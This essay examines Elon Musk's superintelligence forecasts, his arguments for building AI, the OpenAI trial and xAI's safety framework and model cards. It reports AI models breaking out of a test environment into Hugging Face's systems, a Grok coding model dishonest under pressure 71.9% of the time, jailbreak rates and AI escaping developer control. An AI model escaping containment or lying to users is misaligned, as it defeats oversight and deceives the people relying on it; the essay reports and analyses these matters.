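Musk's date for the second threshold has moved less regularly. In March 2024 he put it in 2029. His Riyadh forecast placed it about three years after the first threshold, which gives 2028 or 2029, and that December he thought it might even come in 2027 or 2028. His forecasts then moved later. At Davos in January 2026 he expected AI to pass all human intelligence around 2030, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*. In July he told The Economist "around five years", or about 2031.

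In March 2024, Musk said AI smarter than all humans combined was five years away, and 28 months later he still said it was five years away. Because his predicted date has moved back almost as fast as time has passed, the forecast deserves some suspicion. Musk is also known for missing his own deadlines at Tesla.

But he may still be roughly right. AI agents have now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a forecast of superintelligence in the early 2030s sounds much less eccentric than it did in 2014. His slipping dates are better evidence that his timing is imprecise than that superintelligence isn't coming. If it is as dangerous as he says, a delay of a few years would matter little.

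His remarks from that week in July are also hard to reconcile. He recorded the Economist interview on a Monday. OpenAI then disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That Wednesday, replying to a post on X that mentioned this, Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Perhaps he meant that the process had begun and would take another five years.

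### What governments should do

Musk began by asking for regulation, which was unusual for a technology executive. At MIT in 2014 he said he was increasingly inclined to favour oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. In 2015 he gave money to the Future of Life Institute, which used it, together with a contribution from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to fund 37 research projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, a narrower danger than superintelligence.

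He gave the governors the fullest version of his argument in July 2017. He said governments normally regulate after something has gone wrong. Cars went without seat belts for years and people died, but society survived and eventually made rules. With AI, he argued, there might be no second chance. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, objected that this meant regulating before anyone knew what the problem was. Musk answered that a new agency should first find out what companies were doing, and write rules only once it understood. At South by Southwest he again asked for a public body that would gain insight before it began oversight.

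By September 2018 he sounded defeated. He told Joe Rogan that he had spent years trying to get people to slow AI down or regulate it, and that nobody had listened. He said he worried less than before, mostly because he had become more fatalistic. He was already talking this way more than four years before he founded xAI, though people often connect his later calm with his having an AI company.

Musk returned to the cause in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk was the most famous signatory, although he had founded xAI about two weeks earlier. He now plays down his part. He told Minton Beddoes that he was one of about 500 signatories, but the letter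 had more than 1,000 within days and eventually more than 30,000. No major laboratory paused its training in response.

After the Senate forum that September, he told reporters that AI needed a referee, as sport does. He backed a detailed bill only once, in August 2024, when he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued over serious harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. xAI was training models on that scale, so the bill would have bound Musk's own company. Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month.

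In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded in 2015, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the most prominent public demand to prevent superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This went much further than what Musk had asked for a year earlier. Hinton and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. Musk was not among the signatories announced at the launch, and there is no sign that he has signed since. His absence doesn't show that he had stopped worrying, because one can fear superintelligence and still think a ban unworkable.

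Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had just suggested a regulator run jointly by government and industry when Musk made his own proposal in July 2026. Musk called Hassabis's idea a good starting point but wanted something quicker. Under his plan, the leading companies, including the Chinese ones, would hold a call every week or two, and each would give its rivals a week or two to test a new frontier model before release. If the testers found a serious danger and the developer did nothing about it, the testers would tell the US or Chinese government, which could limit the release. Musk compared this to the American film industry rating its own films, and he wanted it to start immediately.

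He argued that rivals understand the technology and have strong reason to expose one another's failings. He cited Mythos, an Anthropic model with worrying hacking abilities. He said Amazon spotted the danger and called the White House, and that no official would have noticed it alone.

This argument has some merit, since a rival laboratory can probably test a model better in a week than a new agency could. But the incentive he relies on could also lead companies to exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's model to delay its launch. It could equally lead them to go easy on one another, since each will soon have a model for the others to review. The stakes are also much higher than when a child sees an unsuitable film.

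The proposal also reverses the order Musk recommended in 2017, when he thought officials who did not understand AI should learn about it before making rules. He now says it is "quite difficult" for someone in government without deep technical understanding to know whether a model should be released, and he leaves the first judgement to the companies. But when Minton Beddoes mentioned that the US government had stepped in to prevent a wide release of Mythos, Musk said the government should have that power.

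In September Musk seemed to go further when he wrote, "Dario is right." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities, without stopping it, so that safety work could catch up. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic as employees, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

Newspapers took this as support for a slowdown, including the Irish Times in *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) and Bates (2026) in *'Dario is right'*. The commentator Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, was more critical, arguing that Musk had given up nothing by saying the three words. Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days and called it a "sick conspiracy". According to Grech, neither Musk nor Altman had defended it by 17 September. Grech has a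 point about Musk's three words, since they only expressed an opinion, whereas Altman made a promise that people can check.

### Warnings since the rename

Musk has continued his warnings since announcing the name SpaceXSI. On 19 October he wrote on X about people who might be "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences", and said he might be one of them. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) noted that he did not define "one-shotted". In video games the word means killed with a single blow, but Musk seems to have been referring to machines that can talk people into almost anything.

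The next day his biographer Walter Isaacson released a long interview with him on the podcast *The Builders*. The Russian journalist Колиниченко (2026), in *Маск*, reports that Musk sees some chance of a threat to humanity's existence and thinks he can do nothing to stop it. Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026) reports the same and adds that he hoped to push AI in a safer direction by taking part. Both reports are translations, so his exact words are uncertain.

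In a looser account published in China, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk compares how a superintelligence would treat people to how people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He also worries that an AI trained on endless stories about machines destroying humanity might absorb their hostility. If this summary is fair, Musk has a reason to warn people less, because AI companies also train on his warnings. American readers first heard about Musk's hopes for the federal budget, from a preview of the same conversation published three days early, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026).

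Musk's latest known warning came at the start of December, on a podcast from the American magazine Tablet. *Человечество может оказаться под угрозой из-за развития ИИ, заявил Маск* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, reports that he named a natural disaster and a nuclear war as events that could set civilisation back. He added that some "super superintelligence" might go wrong and destroy all or nearly all of us, and that the probability was not zero. He may have doubled the "super" as a joke, or because people now use "super intelligence" for software as ordinary as a spam filter and he needed a stronger term for what he used to mean by it.

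### Whether hope replaced the fear

Musk was hopeful about AI well before the rename. At the Abundance Summit in 2024, where he gave the 10 to 20% figure, he also said the good scenario probably outweighed the bad one. At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, he again said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and added that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen (Hetzner, 2025).

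By July 2026 Musk talked far more about his hopes for AI. He told The Economist that the most likely future was an "age of amazing abundance" in which robots make so much that money stops mattering by 2036. When he listed what could derail this, he named a pandemic and a world war but not AI. He then accepted in the same interview that the risk from AI was real, and on the Tablet podcast in December he himself listed superintelligence among the possible catastrophes.

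Musk has become more hopeful about superintelligence, but he still says that it could kill everyone, and he still expects it within a few years, though the year keeps changing. His position on stopping it has changed much more. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. In July 2026 he told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". His support for Amodei that September is compatible with this, since Amodei asked companies to slow down, not to stop. It is harder to reconcile with "Let's enjoy the ride", which is how Musk summarized his philosophy in July.

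Musk gives two reasons for the change, that abundance is the most likely outcome and that nobody can stop AI anyway. He has not said that he changed his position because the danger is smaller than he thought. He already believed the first reason in 2024, when he was still willing to back a law, so his case for changing depends largely on the second. If nobody can stop AI, it makes sense to accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster and hope for the best. But if governments and a handful of companies, including one he runs, could slow it down, the odds he gave in 2024 and 2025 are a strong argument that they should.

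## Musk's reasons for building what he calls dangerous

Musk no longer tries to stop AI because he thinks somebody will build it anyway, which is also one of his reasons for building it himself. Building a technology can be consistent with fearing it. Many physicists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. Musk has also argued that the world needs a rival to Google and OpenAI, that a curious AI would want to keep people around, and that people could merge with machines or survive on Mars. These arguments vary a lot in quality, and the one about rivals was better when he first made it than it is now.

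### Taking part in what is coming anyway

Musk made this argument on 14 July 2023, when he presented xAI in a live audio talk on Twitter. He said that he had struggled with AGI for a long time and had been reluctant to work on it. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, quotes the main passage. The argument runs:

1. "AGI is going to happen", whether or not Musk helps to build it.
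2. A spectator "can't do much to influence the outcome".
3. A participant can, by building something better than the other companies would.
4. So Musk should take part.

"Going to happen" could mean that somebody will eventually build AGI, or that nobody can change when or how it is built. The first claim is plausible, but it leaves open whether Musk should speed up its development or slow it down. He rejected the second in the same talk. According to a transcript on Readwise, a reading app, he guessed that AGI would arrive around 2029 and said that a delay of six to twelve months would be no great loss, and that if making AGI safe took a year, it would probably be worth it.

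Musk also said people often told him that regulation in the West would only let China leap ahead. He had therefore warned senior leaders on a recent visit to China that a digital superintelligence could end up in charge, and he thought they had taken the point. His account makes international agreement sound less hopeless than he now suggests, because a government that fears losing power to a machine has a selfish reason to accept limits.

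Musk said on a podcast in February 2026 that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. The most direct objection came from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence, who replied that people could still call for an international ban on developing it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Bensinger agrees that a ban is not the default outcome but sees no better option.

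Musk's best answer is that no company can bring about a ban by itself. If he had closed xAI in 2023, the other companies would have carried on. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported pre-trial testimony from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, that even the head of Google DeepMind felt he was in a race he couldn't leave. One company acting alone probably can't prevent AI, but a group of governments might be able to. Each company that joins the race because it believes nobody can stop it also makes it a little harder for governments to do so.

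Even as a spectator, Musk had access that few others outside the industry did. Before he had his own AI company, he addressed the US governors and paid for safety research. He says he warned President Obama about AI in person in 2015, although OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him in court whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Musk could fairly reply that none of this slowed anyone down. Owning a leading company also gives him influence he lacked before. Under his July 2026 plan for testing new models, for example, the leading companies would be the first to judge one another's work, though this is partly because he designed the plan that way.

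Whether Musk's participation makes things better depends on how carefully his company works, which no general argument can settle. The argument for joining a race he can't stop also supports only reluctant participation, so he should welcome anything that would slow all the competitors at once. After his company had built Colossus, Musk wrote on X that he had resisted AI for too long and had been "living in denial", but that "now it is game on", according to Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He "Resisted AI Too Long"*. His support for Amodei in September fits reluctant participation better than that post does.

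### A counterweight to Google, then to OpenAI

Musk has used this argument twice, for OpenAI in 2015 and for xAI in 2023:

1. One company could come to dominate AI, giving us a "unipolar world".
2. The people who run that company, or the pressures on them, make it unsafe.
3. "Competition makes companies honest."
4. So Musk should build a competitor.

Musk first justified building AI as a response to Google. He and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, were close friends who argued about AI, and Page once called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk told the jury in Oakland that OpenAI exists because of that insult, Roytburg reported. Google had bought DeepMind, and in Musk's view it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", with nothing to balance it. He told the court that he wanted a "counterpoint", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries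 About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. At the xAI launch, he had said that Google had about three-quarters of the talent and that Page needed only one ally among the company's leaders to control it completely. He reasoned that the opposite of Google would be an open-source non-profit.

This was a reasonable argument in 2015. Google was far ahead, and a charity with no shareholders was a different kind of organisation. Acting on the argument also hurt Musk's relationship with Page. Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google, and testified that Page never spoke to him again, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. His motives may have been less pure than he told the jury. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes him as obsessed with the idea of Hassabis and his employers dominating AI, and says that he and Altman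 wanted to reach AGI first. His worry about Google could still be right even if he also wanted to win.

By 2023 the argument was weaker, because AI already had several strong competitors, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. If companies are equally strong, adding a second cuts the largest share of the field from 100% to 50%, while adding a fifth cuts it only from 25% to 20%. Musk could argue that Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI were pulling away from the rest. Kyle Kosic, one of xAI's first engineers, made a similar argument at the company's launch. He thought the biggest danger of AI was monopoly by a couple of companies, because the money needed to train large models gives their owners interests that differ from everyone else's.

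But xAI needed the same money. In 2023 Musk said that xAI had an advantage over Google and Microsoft because it was not publicly traded and so faced no market pressure. SpaceX then bought xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026, so his company now faces the market pressure he had attributed to its rivals. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that, even before the share sale, he told the jury that people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns" and later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit.

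Savitt asked Musk why he hadn't started another non-profit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. Musk replied that he had thought of OpenAI as his non-profit, "but they stole it", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. His answer explains his grievance but not his choice in 2023. A better defence would be that a charity can't raise enough money to build frontier models, which is the defence OpenAI used against him.

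A new competitor may also speed up the race it was meant to make safer. If the leading company is a year ahead, it can test a dangerous model for much of that year without losing its place. If a well-funded newcomer closes the gap to three months, the leader can test for only three months, and the newcomer will want to test even less because it is trying to catch up.

Russell testified for Musk, but he gave the jury much of the material for this objection. He was the only expert Musk's lawyers called on AI technology itself, at $5,000 an hour. He testified that whoever developed AGI first would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, and that this "winner take all" contest was itself a threat to humanity. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, he spoke of a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". Musk's lawyers meant this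 testimony to count against OpenAI, but it applies equally to xAI, which joined the same contest eight years after OpenAI.

Russell had gone further in his pre-trial testimony in December 2025. He thought people would accept a risk of extinction from AI of about one in 100 million a year, and that making these systems more capable did not seem "a sensible move" given current knowledge of safety. Musk's old estimate of 10%, spread evenly over ten years, comes to 1% a year, which is about a million times Russell's limit.

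Musk could answer that a winner-take-all contest makes it more important who wins. That is right, but for his entry to reduce the risk, he would have to be clearly safer than his rivals and have a good chance of winning, and they would have to avoid becoming much more dangerous under the added pressure. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if an existing company reaches superintelligence first and 10% if Musk does, because he is more careful, and that he has a one in five chance of winning. If his entry changes nothing else, the total risk falls from 15% to 14%. But if the extra pressure makes his rivals only 1.25 percentage points more dangerous, the total is back at 15%.

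Musk's previous attempt doesn't inspire confidence. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. By his own account, it had become closed and "voracious for profit" by 2023, and he founded xAI partly to balance it. At xAI's launch, he said that fate loves irony and that he hoped the new company would not turn out even worse.

The judge in Musk's lawsuit also noticed the tension. On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer argued that Russell should be free to testify about extinction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. According to Ortutay, she pointed out that, "despite these risks", Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space", and said that people did not want the future of humanity in his hands. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying "eviscerating" instead of "creating", which would make it a remark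 about his attack on OpenAI, but "creating" makes better sense after "despite these risks". She was talking to lawyers about what evidence to allow, and she made no finding about his motives.

The counterweight argument answers the first half of her remark, since a counterweight has to be in the same space. The second half is harder for Musk to answer. A company meant to prevent too much power in one place should be controlled by someone people trust more, and the trial produced evidence that Musk wanted a great deal of power himself. In 2017 he sought majority control of OpenAI and the job of chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk had said "people needed to know he was in charge". Savitt implied that Musk's fears about safety grew stronger whenever somebody else was in control. Brockman and Savitt were both on the other side of the case, and Musk accused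 Altman of wanting control too.

Musk once suggested a remedy for the worry about control. At the xAI launch, he said that any verified human who wanted a vote in the company's future should have one, perhaps for a ten-dollar fee. This would have addressed the worry better than anything he said in court, but he offered it only as the best idea he had at the time.

In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

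### An AI that finds people interesting

The first two arguments would let almost anyone with enough money build AI. This one is about what Musk would build. On the witness stand he compared an AI much smarter than people to a "very smart child", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Parents can't control such a child once it has grown up, but they can teach it to be honest and good. The value that he most wants to teach is curiosity:

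1. People can't stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so its values have to protect them.
2. Giving it a moral code is dangerous, because a code can flip into its opposite.
3. An AI that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking" avoids this danger.
4. Such an AI would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity".
5. So it would keep humanity alive.

*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quoted Musk's central claims when he first made them. Musk defended them at much greater length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

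Musk argued to Patel that people could not keep control of a mind a million times more capable than all of theirs, and he is probably right. But companies have to train a long series of weaker systems first, and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that those systems should follow orders. If an obedient AI starts doing something terrible in the name of curiosity, its owner can tell it to stop, whereas an AI that cares only about curiosity has no reason to listen. An owner can also start with obedience and choose curiosity later, but can't do it the other way round.

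Musk's worry about moral codes comes from what AI researchers call the Waluigi effect, after a video game character who is the opposite of the heroic Luigi. The idea is that training a system to be good also gives it a precise idea of what bad means, and a small disturbance might flip it from one to the other. Alexander found little evidence for this in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and the training worked. He added that a curious AI could presumably flip too, into one that preferred dull moon rocks to interesting people.

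Musk replies that nobody can invert physics, because there is no such thing as "not physics". This is true of facts, but an AI that knows all of physics could still have any goal. He makes a better point about honesty, often citing HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and concludes that it should deliver them dead. A company that trains an AI to hide what it believes will find it harder to check what the AI believes about anything else.

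Nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended way. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many goals could produce that behaviour. Alexander imagined an AI that passes every test by exploring jungles and icy moons, but whose real goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that training an AI to seek the truth does not make it care about truth, and they offer Grok's public failures as an example.

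Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists were very successful at seeking the truth about physics, yet this did not make their governments kind. Musk answered that people stuck in a bad system do their physics within it, but this rather supports Patel's point. The essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* draws a distinction that Musk's argument needs. Most people want truths because they are useful for something else, while a child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them for their own sake. Testing an AI's rocket designs against reality, as Musk proposed to Patel, rewards the AI for being right about rockets, but doesn't show what it wants the rockets for or whether it is being honest with the people who ordered them.

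Even a perfectly curious AI might not be good for us. Alexander pointed out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, learn the principles and simulate the rest. Or it might study human happiness thoroughly and then lose interest, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats. Yudkowsky and Soares add that happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce knowledge.

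Musk often argues that people are interesting by comparing Earth with Mars, which he loves but which is mostly rocks. But a superintelligence could fill the Earth with something more interesting than either people or rocks. When Patel raised this objection, Musk gave his best reply, which was that getting rid of humanity would gain the AI only a few more robots, all much the same, and it would lose the chance to see how people develop. Sparing us could indeed take very little from the AI. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system would hardly miss our share.

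This reply only works once the AI has spread beyond Earth. Until then, it needs the same land and electricity as people, and people could still switch it off or build a rival. Zvi also objected that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. An AI that valued the information in humanity could keep a recording.

Musk told Patel that the plan wasn't certain to work but that trying was better than not trying. He also said xAI was building tools to trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their source. Those tools would help with any goal, including obedience, and are more promising than curiosity itself. Alexander, who liked the idea of a curious AI, thought that understanding the universe could be one of its goals but not the whole plan for keeping people safe. If curiosity were one value among several, and kindness another, most of his examples would be much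 less convincing. But somebody would then have to give the machine a moral code, which Musk had hoped to avoid.

### Merging with machines

Musk testified that the goal of Neuralink was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". The idea is that people could share in superintelligence instead of being left behind by it:

1. People will lose their influence if machines become far more intelligent than they are.
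2. A brain implant could connect a person closely with an AI.
3. Connected people could keep up with AI.
4. So implants make superintelligence safer.

A fast connection to a computer doesn't make a person's brain cleverer. If a weak chess player has an instant link to the best chess program, the pair will play very well, but only because the player accepts the program's moves. Connecting people to AI also wouldn't change the human share of all intelligence, which Musk himself told Patel may end up below 1%. He said it was hard to imagine humans being in charge if that happened.

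Implants are also unlikely to reach most people in time. In July Musk expected AI to surpass all people combined in about five years. To give implants to even one person in a hundred by then, surgeons would have to operate on 80 million people, or about 44,000 a day. A much smaller group could have the operation in time, but everyone else would then depend on the few who shared in superintelligence, and Musk founded OpenAI to prevent something like that.

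Musk has a good reply to the chess example, but merging with AI would leave the main problem unsolved, because somebody would still have to make the AI care what its human partner wanted. His reply is that the older parts of the human brain, which produce hunger, fear and affection, are much less clever than the cortex, yet the cortex spends most of its time serving them. People might similarly supply the desires and leave the thinking to the AI. But both parts of the brain grew together in one body and die if it dies, whereas an AI in a data centre would lose nothing when its human partner died.

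The argument also supports Neuralink more than xAI. Merging with AI does require an AI, but Musk doesn't have to be the one who builds it, and people would have more time to prepare if nobody built superintelligence soon.

### Mars as insurance

Musk wanted to send people to Mars long before he had an AI company, and he told the jury that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it". The argument for the insurance goes like this:

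1. Conscious life is rare, and may exist only on Earth.
2. A catastrophe on Earth could end it.
3. A colony on Mars that could support itself would survive.
4. So settling Mars protects conscious life, including from AI.

At the xAI launch, he supported the first step by saying that he had never seen any evidence of aliens. He added that the Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce conscious beings and may have only 500 million more before the Sun makes it too hot. If evolution had taken 10% longer, conscious beings might never have appeared. This is a fair reason to be careful with the only life we know of, though it doesn't prove that life is rare elsewhere.

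AI is the weak point in the idea of Mars as an escape. In 2012, Musk told Hassabis in the canteen of his rocket factory why he was building Mars rockets, according to a biography extract by Isaacson (2023). Hassabis is usually credited with replying that AI would follow people to Mars. Zvi recalls that this reply supposedly made Musk see that a colony was no escape. A superintelligence could build rockets or send itself by radio, and a colony that relied on computers for its air would be easy to take over. It might not need to follow, because Musk's colonists would probably bring Grok with them.

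When Patel put this to Musk in February 2026, Musk changed his account of what settling Mars would protect. He said he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that the important thing was for consciousness and intelligence to continue, ideally including the human kind. He wanted to make sure that humans were "along for the ride". On this view, a Mars inhabited only by machines could still count as a partial success. This makes his argument consistent again, but it means that settling Mars no longer offers people much protection from AI.

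Musk could have given the more modest answer that a colony would protect people from an asteroid, a nuclear war or a virus designed with an AI's help. Such a virus could hardly survive a journey of many months without killing the crew or being detected. These are good reasons to build rockets, but not to build an AI company. A colony also won't provide this protection for decades, because it must first be able to survive without supplies from Earth.

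### Whether any of these arguments supports the name

At most, these arguments justify Musk in building AI, and even the better ones come with conditions. If he is building it because AI is inevitable, he should want everyone to slow down together. If he means to counterbalance other AI companies, his own has to be safer than theirs. Neither argument requires him to call Grok or a voice model "Super Intelligence" in 2026, before the company has built anything that fits the older meaning of the term.

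The counterweight argument comes closest to giving Musk a reason for the name. A rival to Google and OpenAI needs talented people and a lot of money, and an ambitious name might attract both. But the name also signals to competitors that he is pursuing superintelligence as fast as he can. That gives them a reason to hurry, so a company worried about the race would choose a less ambitious name.

Musk's emphasis on truth-seeking gives him a reason to be careful with the term "Super Intelligence". He told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct". The term is correct under the federal definition, which also covers spam filters, but many people will take it as a claim about how clever the product is. The president also prefers the term, which makes it close to the politically correct choice.

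In 2023 Musk said that nothing deserved the name AGI, a much lower standard than superintelligence, until it had solved at least one fundamental question. He asked where the solution was to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. When he announced the name SpaceXSI, he did not cite any such question that his company's AI had solved.

Musk also told Patel, at least half jokingly, that company names tend to turn out ironic because the most ironic outcome is the most likely. He gave OpenAI, which is closed, and Stability AI, which is unstable, as examples. He said he had chosen X because its opposite was hard to think of, an advantage that "Super Intelligence" lacks.

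## Safety practice at Musk's AI company

Musk's best arguments for building AI depend on his company being more careful than its rivals. Outsiders can partly check whether it is, because the company has published safety reports on recent versions of Grok and a plan for handling dangerous models, and independent experts have graded its work. This record is better evidence of concern than the company's new name, which Musk accepted in a six-word reply.

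The company tested and disclosed more in 2026 than in 2025, but it still does very little publicly about the danger Musk talks about most.

### The safety framework

Several large AI developers publish a framework that sets out which dangers they test for and when they would hold back a model. Musk's company was slow to finish its own. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 20 February, promised an update within three months, but xAI (2025) did not issue it until 20 August, three months late.

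In the newest known version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) names four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. To guard against it, the company trains its models not to deceive or flatter users, tests AI agents in sealed environments and monitors models after release.

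The framework covers Musk's main fear, but its tone is very different from his. The company calls exact scenarios "speculative" and gives as an example "speculation that a superintelligent AI system hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". That description is fair, since nobody can describe such an escape in detail.

The previous version, which xAI (2025) updated on 30 December, contained the same passage and two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Both limits were loose, because someone trying to make a weapon can ask more than twenty questions, and a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would have met the second limit.

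The June version has no numerical limits. The company says it will compare each risk with unspecified "risk tiers", add a safety margin and make an overall judgement. It promises to develop or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it may offer the model only to trusted customers, restrict some features or repeat the assessment. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the company may close users' accounts or temporarily shut the system down.

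The promise is broader than the old limits, which applied only to release, but outsiders can't tell whether the company keeps it, whereas they could see when a model exceeded the old limits. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a week after publishing the August 2025 framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the limit of 50%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant. The same release would not break any published limit under the June framework.

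### Safety reports for recent models

AI companies usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, when they release an important model. Musk's company has become more reliable about this, with one lapse in 2026:

- **Grok 4** came out on 9 July 2025 without a report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.
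- **Grok 4.1** and **Grok 4.20** have reports dated November 2025 and April 2026.
- **Grok 4.5** came out on 9 July 2026, again without a report, according to the trade-press article by Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The company has since published SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*.
- **Grok 4.6** has a report dated 12 August 2026, the day the model went on sale in the European Union.
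- **Grok 4.7**, released on 21 September, has one that includes tests of its safeguards, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.

EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that the next model, Grok 4.8, was still in training on 10 November.

In its belated Grok 4 report, xAI acknowledged that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes and that hidden instructions could hijack them. The company said new safeguards removed most of the risk.

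### What the Grok 4.6 report contains

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is mostly about how well the model works, but about eleven pages cover dangerous abilities and safeguards. These are some of the safety results, with the previous model for comparison:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Gave way to standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) | 0.73% | 0.04% |
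| Gave way to StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Refused dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
| Complied with dual-use or harmful hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Failed to respond safely to users at risk of self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Was dishonest under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

The failure rates are low, though three rose. The honesty figures are not directly comparable with the much worse 71.9% of 2025, because they come from a revised MASK test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

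On HackerBench, a test of hacking requests, rival models complied with 22.8% to 35.7% of requests, much more often than Grok. But SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse. Many hacking requests are useful to people who defend computers, and a rival that chose to help them would score badly. Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless requests in the test, which supports the company's defence that its approach blocks dangerous uses without getting in the way of legitimate ones.

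Without its safeguards, the model scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged about 22% in 2025. SpaceXAI concluded that the model would give only "limited actionable uplift" to someone already trained, and that its dual-use knowledge was below the thresholds in the company's framework. The June text doesn't include those thresholds, so readers can't check whether the model is below them. If a model knows this much about virology, safety depends heavily on whether users can get around its refusals.

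The report also describes how well Grok can improve AI. An early version spent five hours trying to speed up its own chat service, tested 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which are now in use. The gains were small, 1.5% and 3.1% for different parts of the work. SpaceXAI presents this as a strength, and commercially it is, but it is also an early form of what many safety researchers fear, AI that improves AI faster than people can check the results. The framework does not list this risk among its four main dangers.

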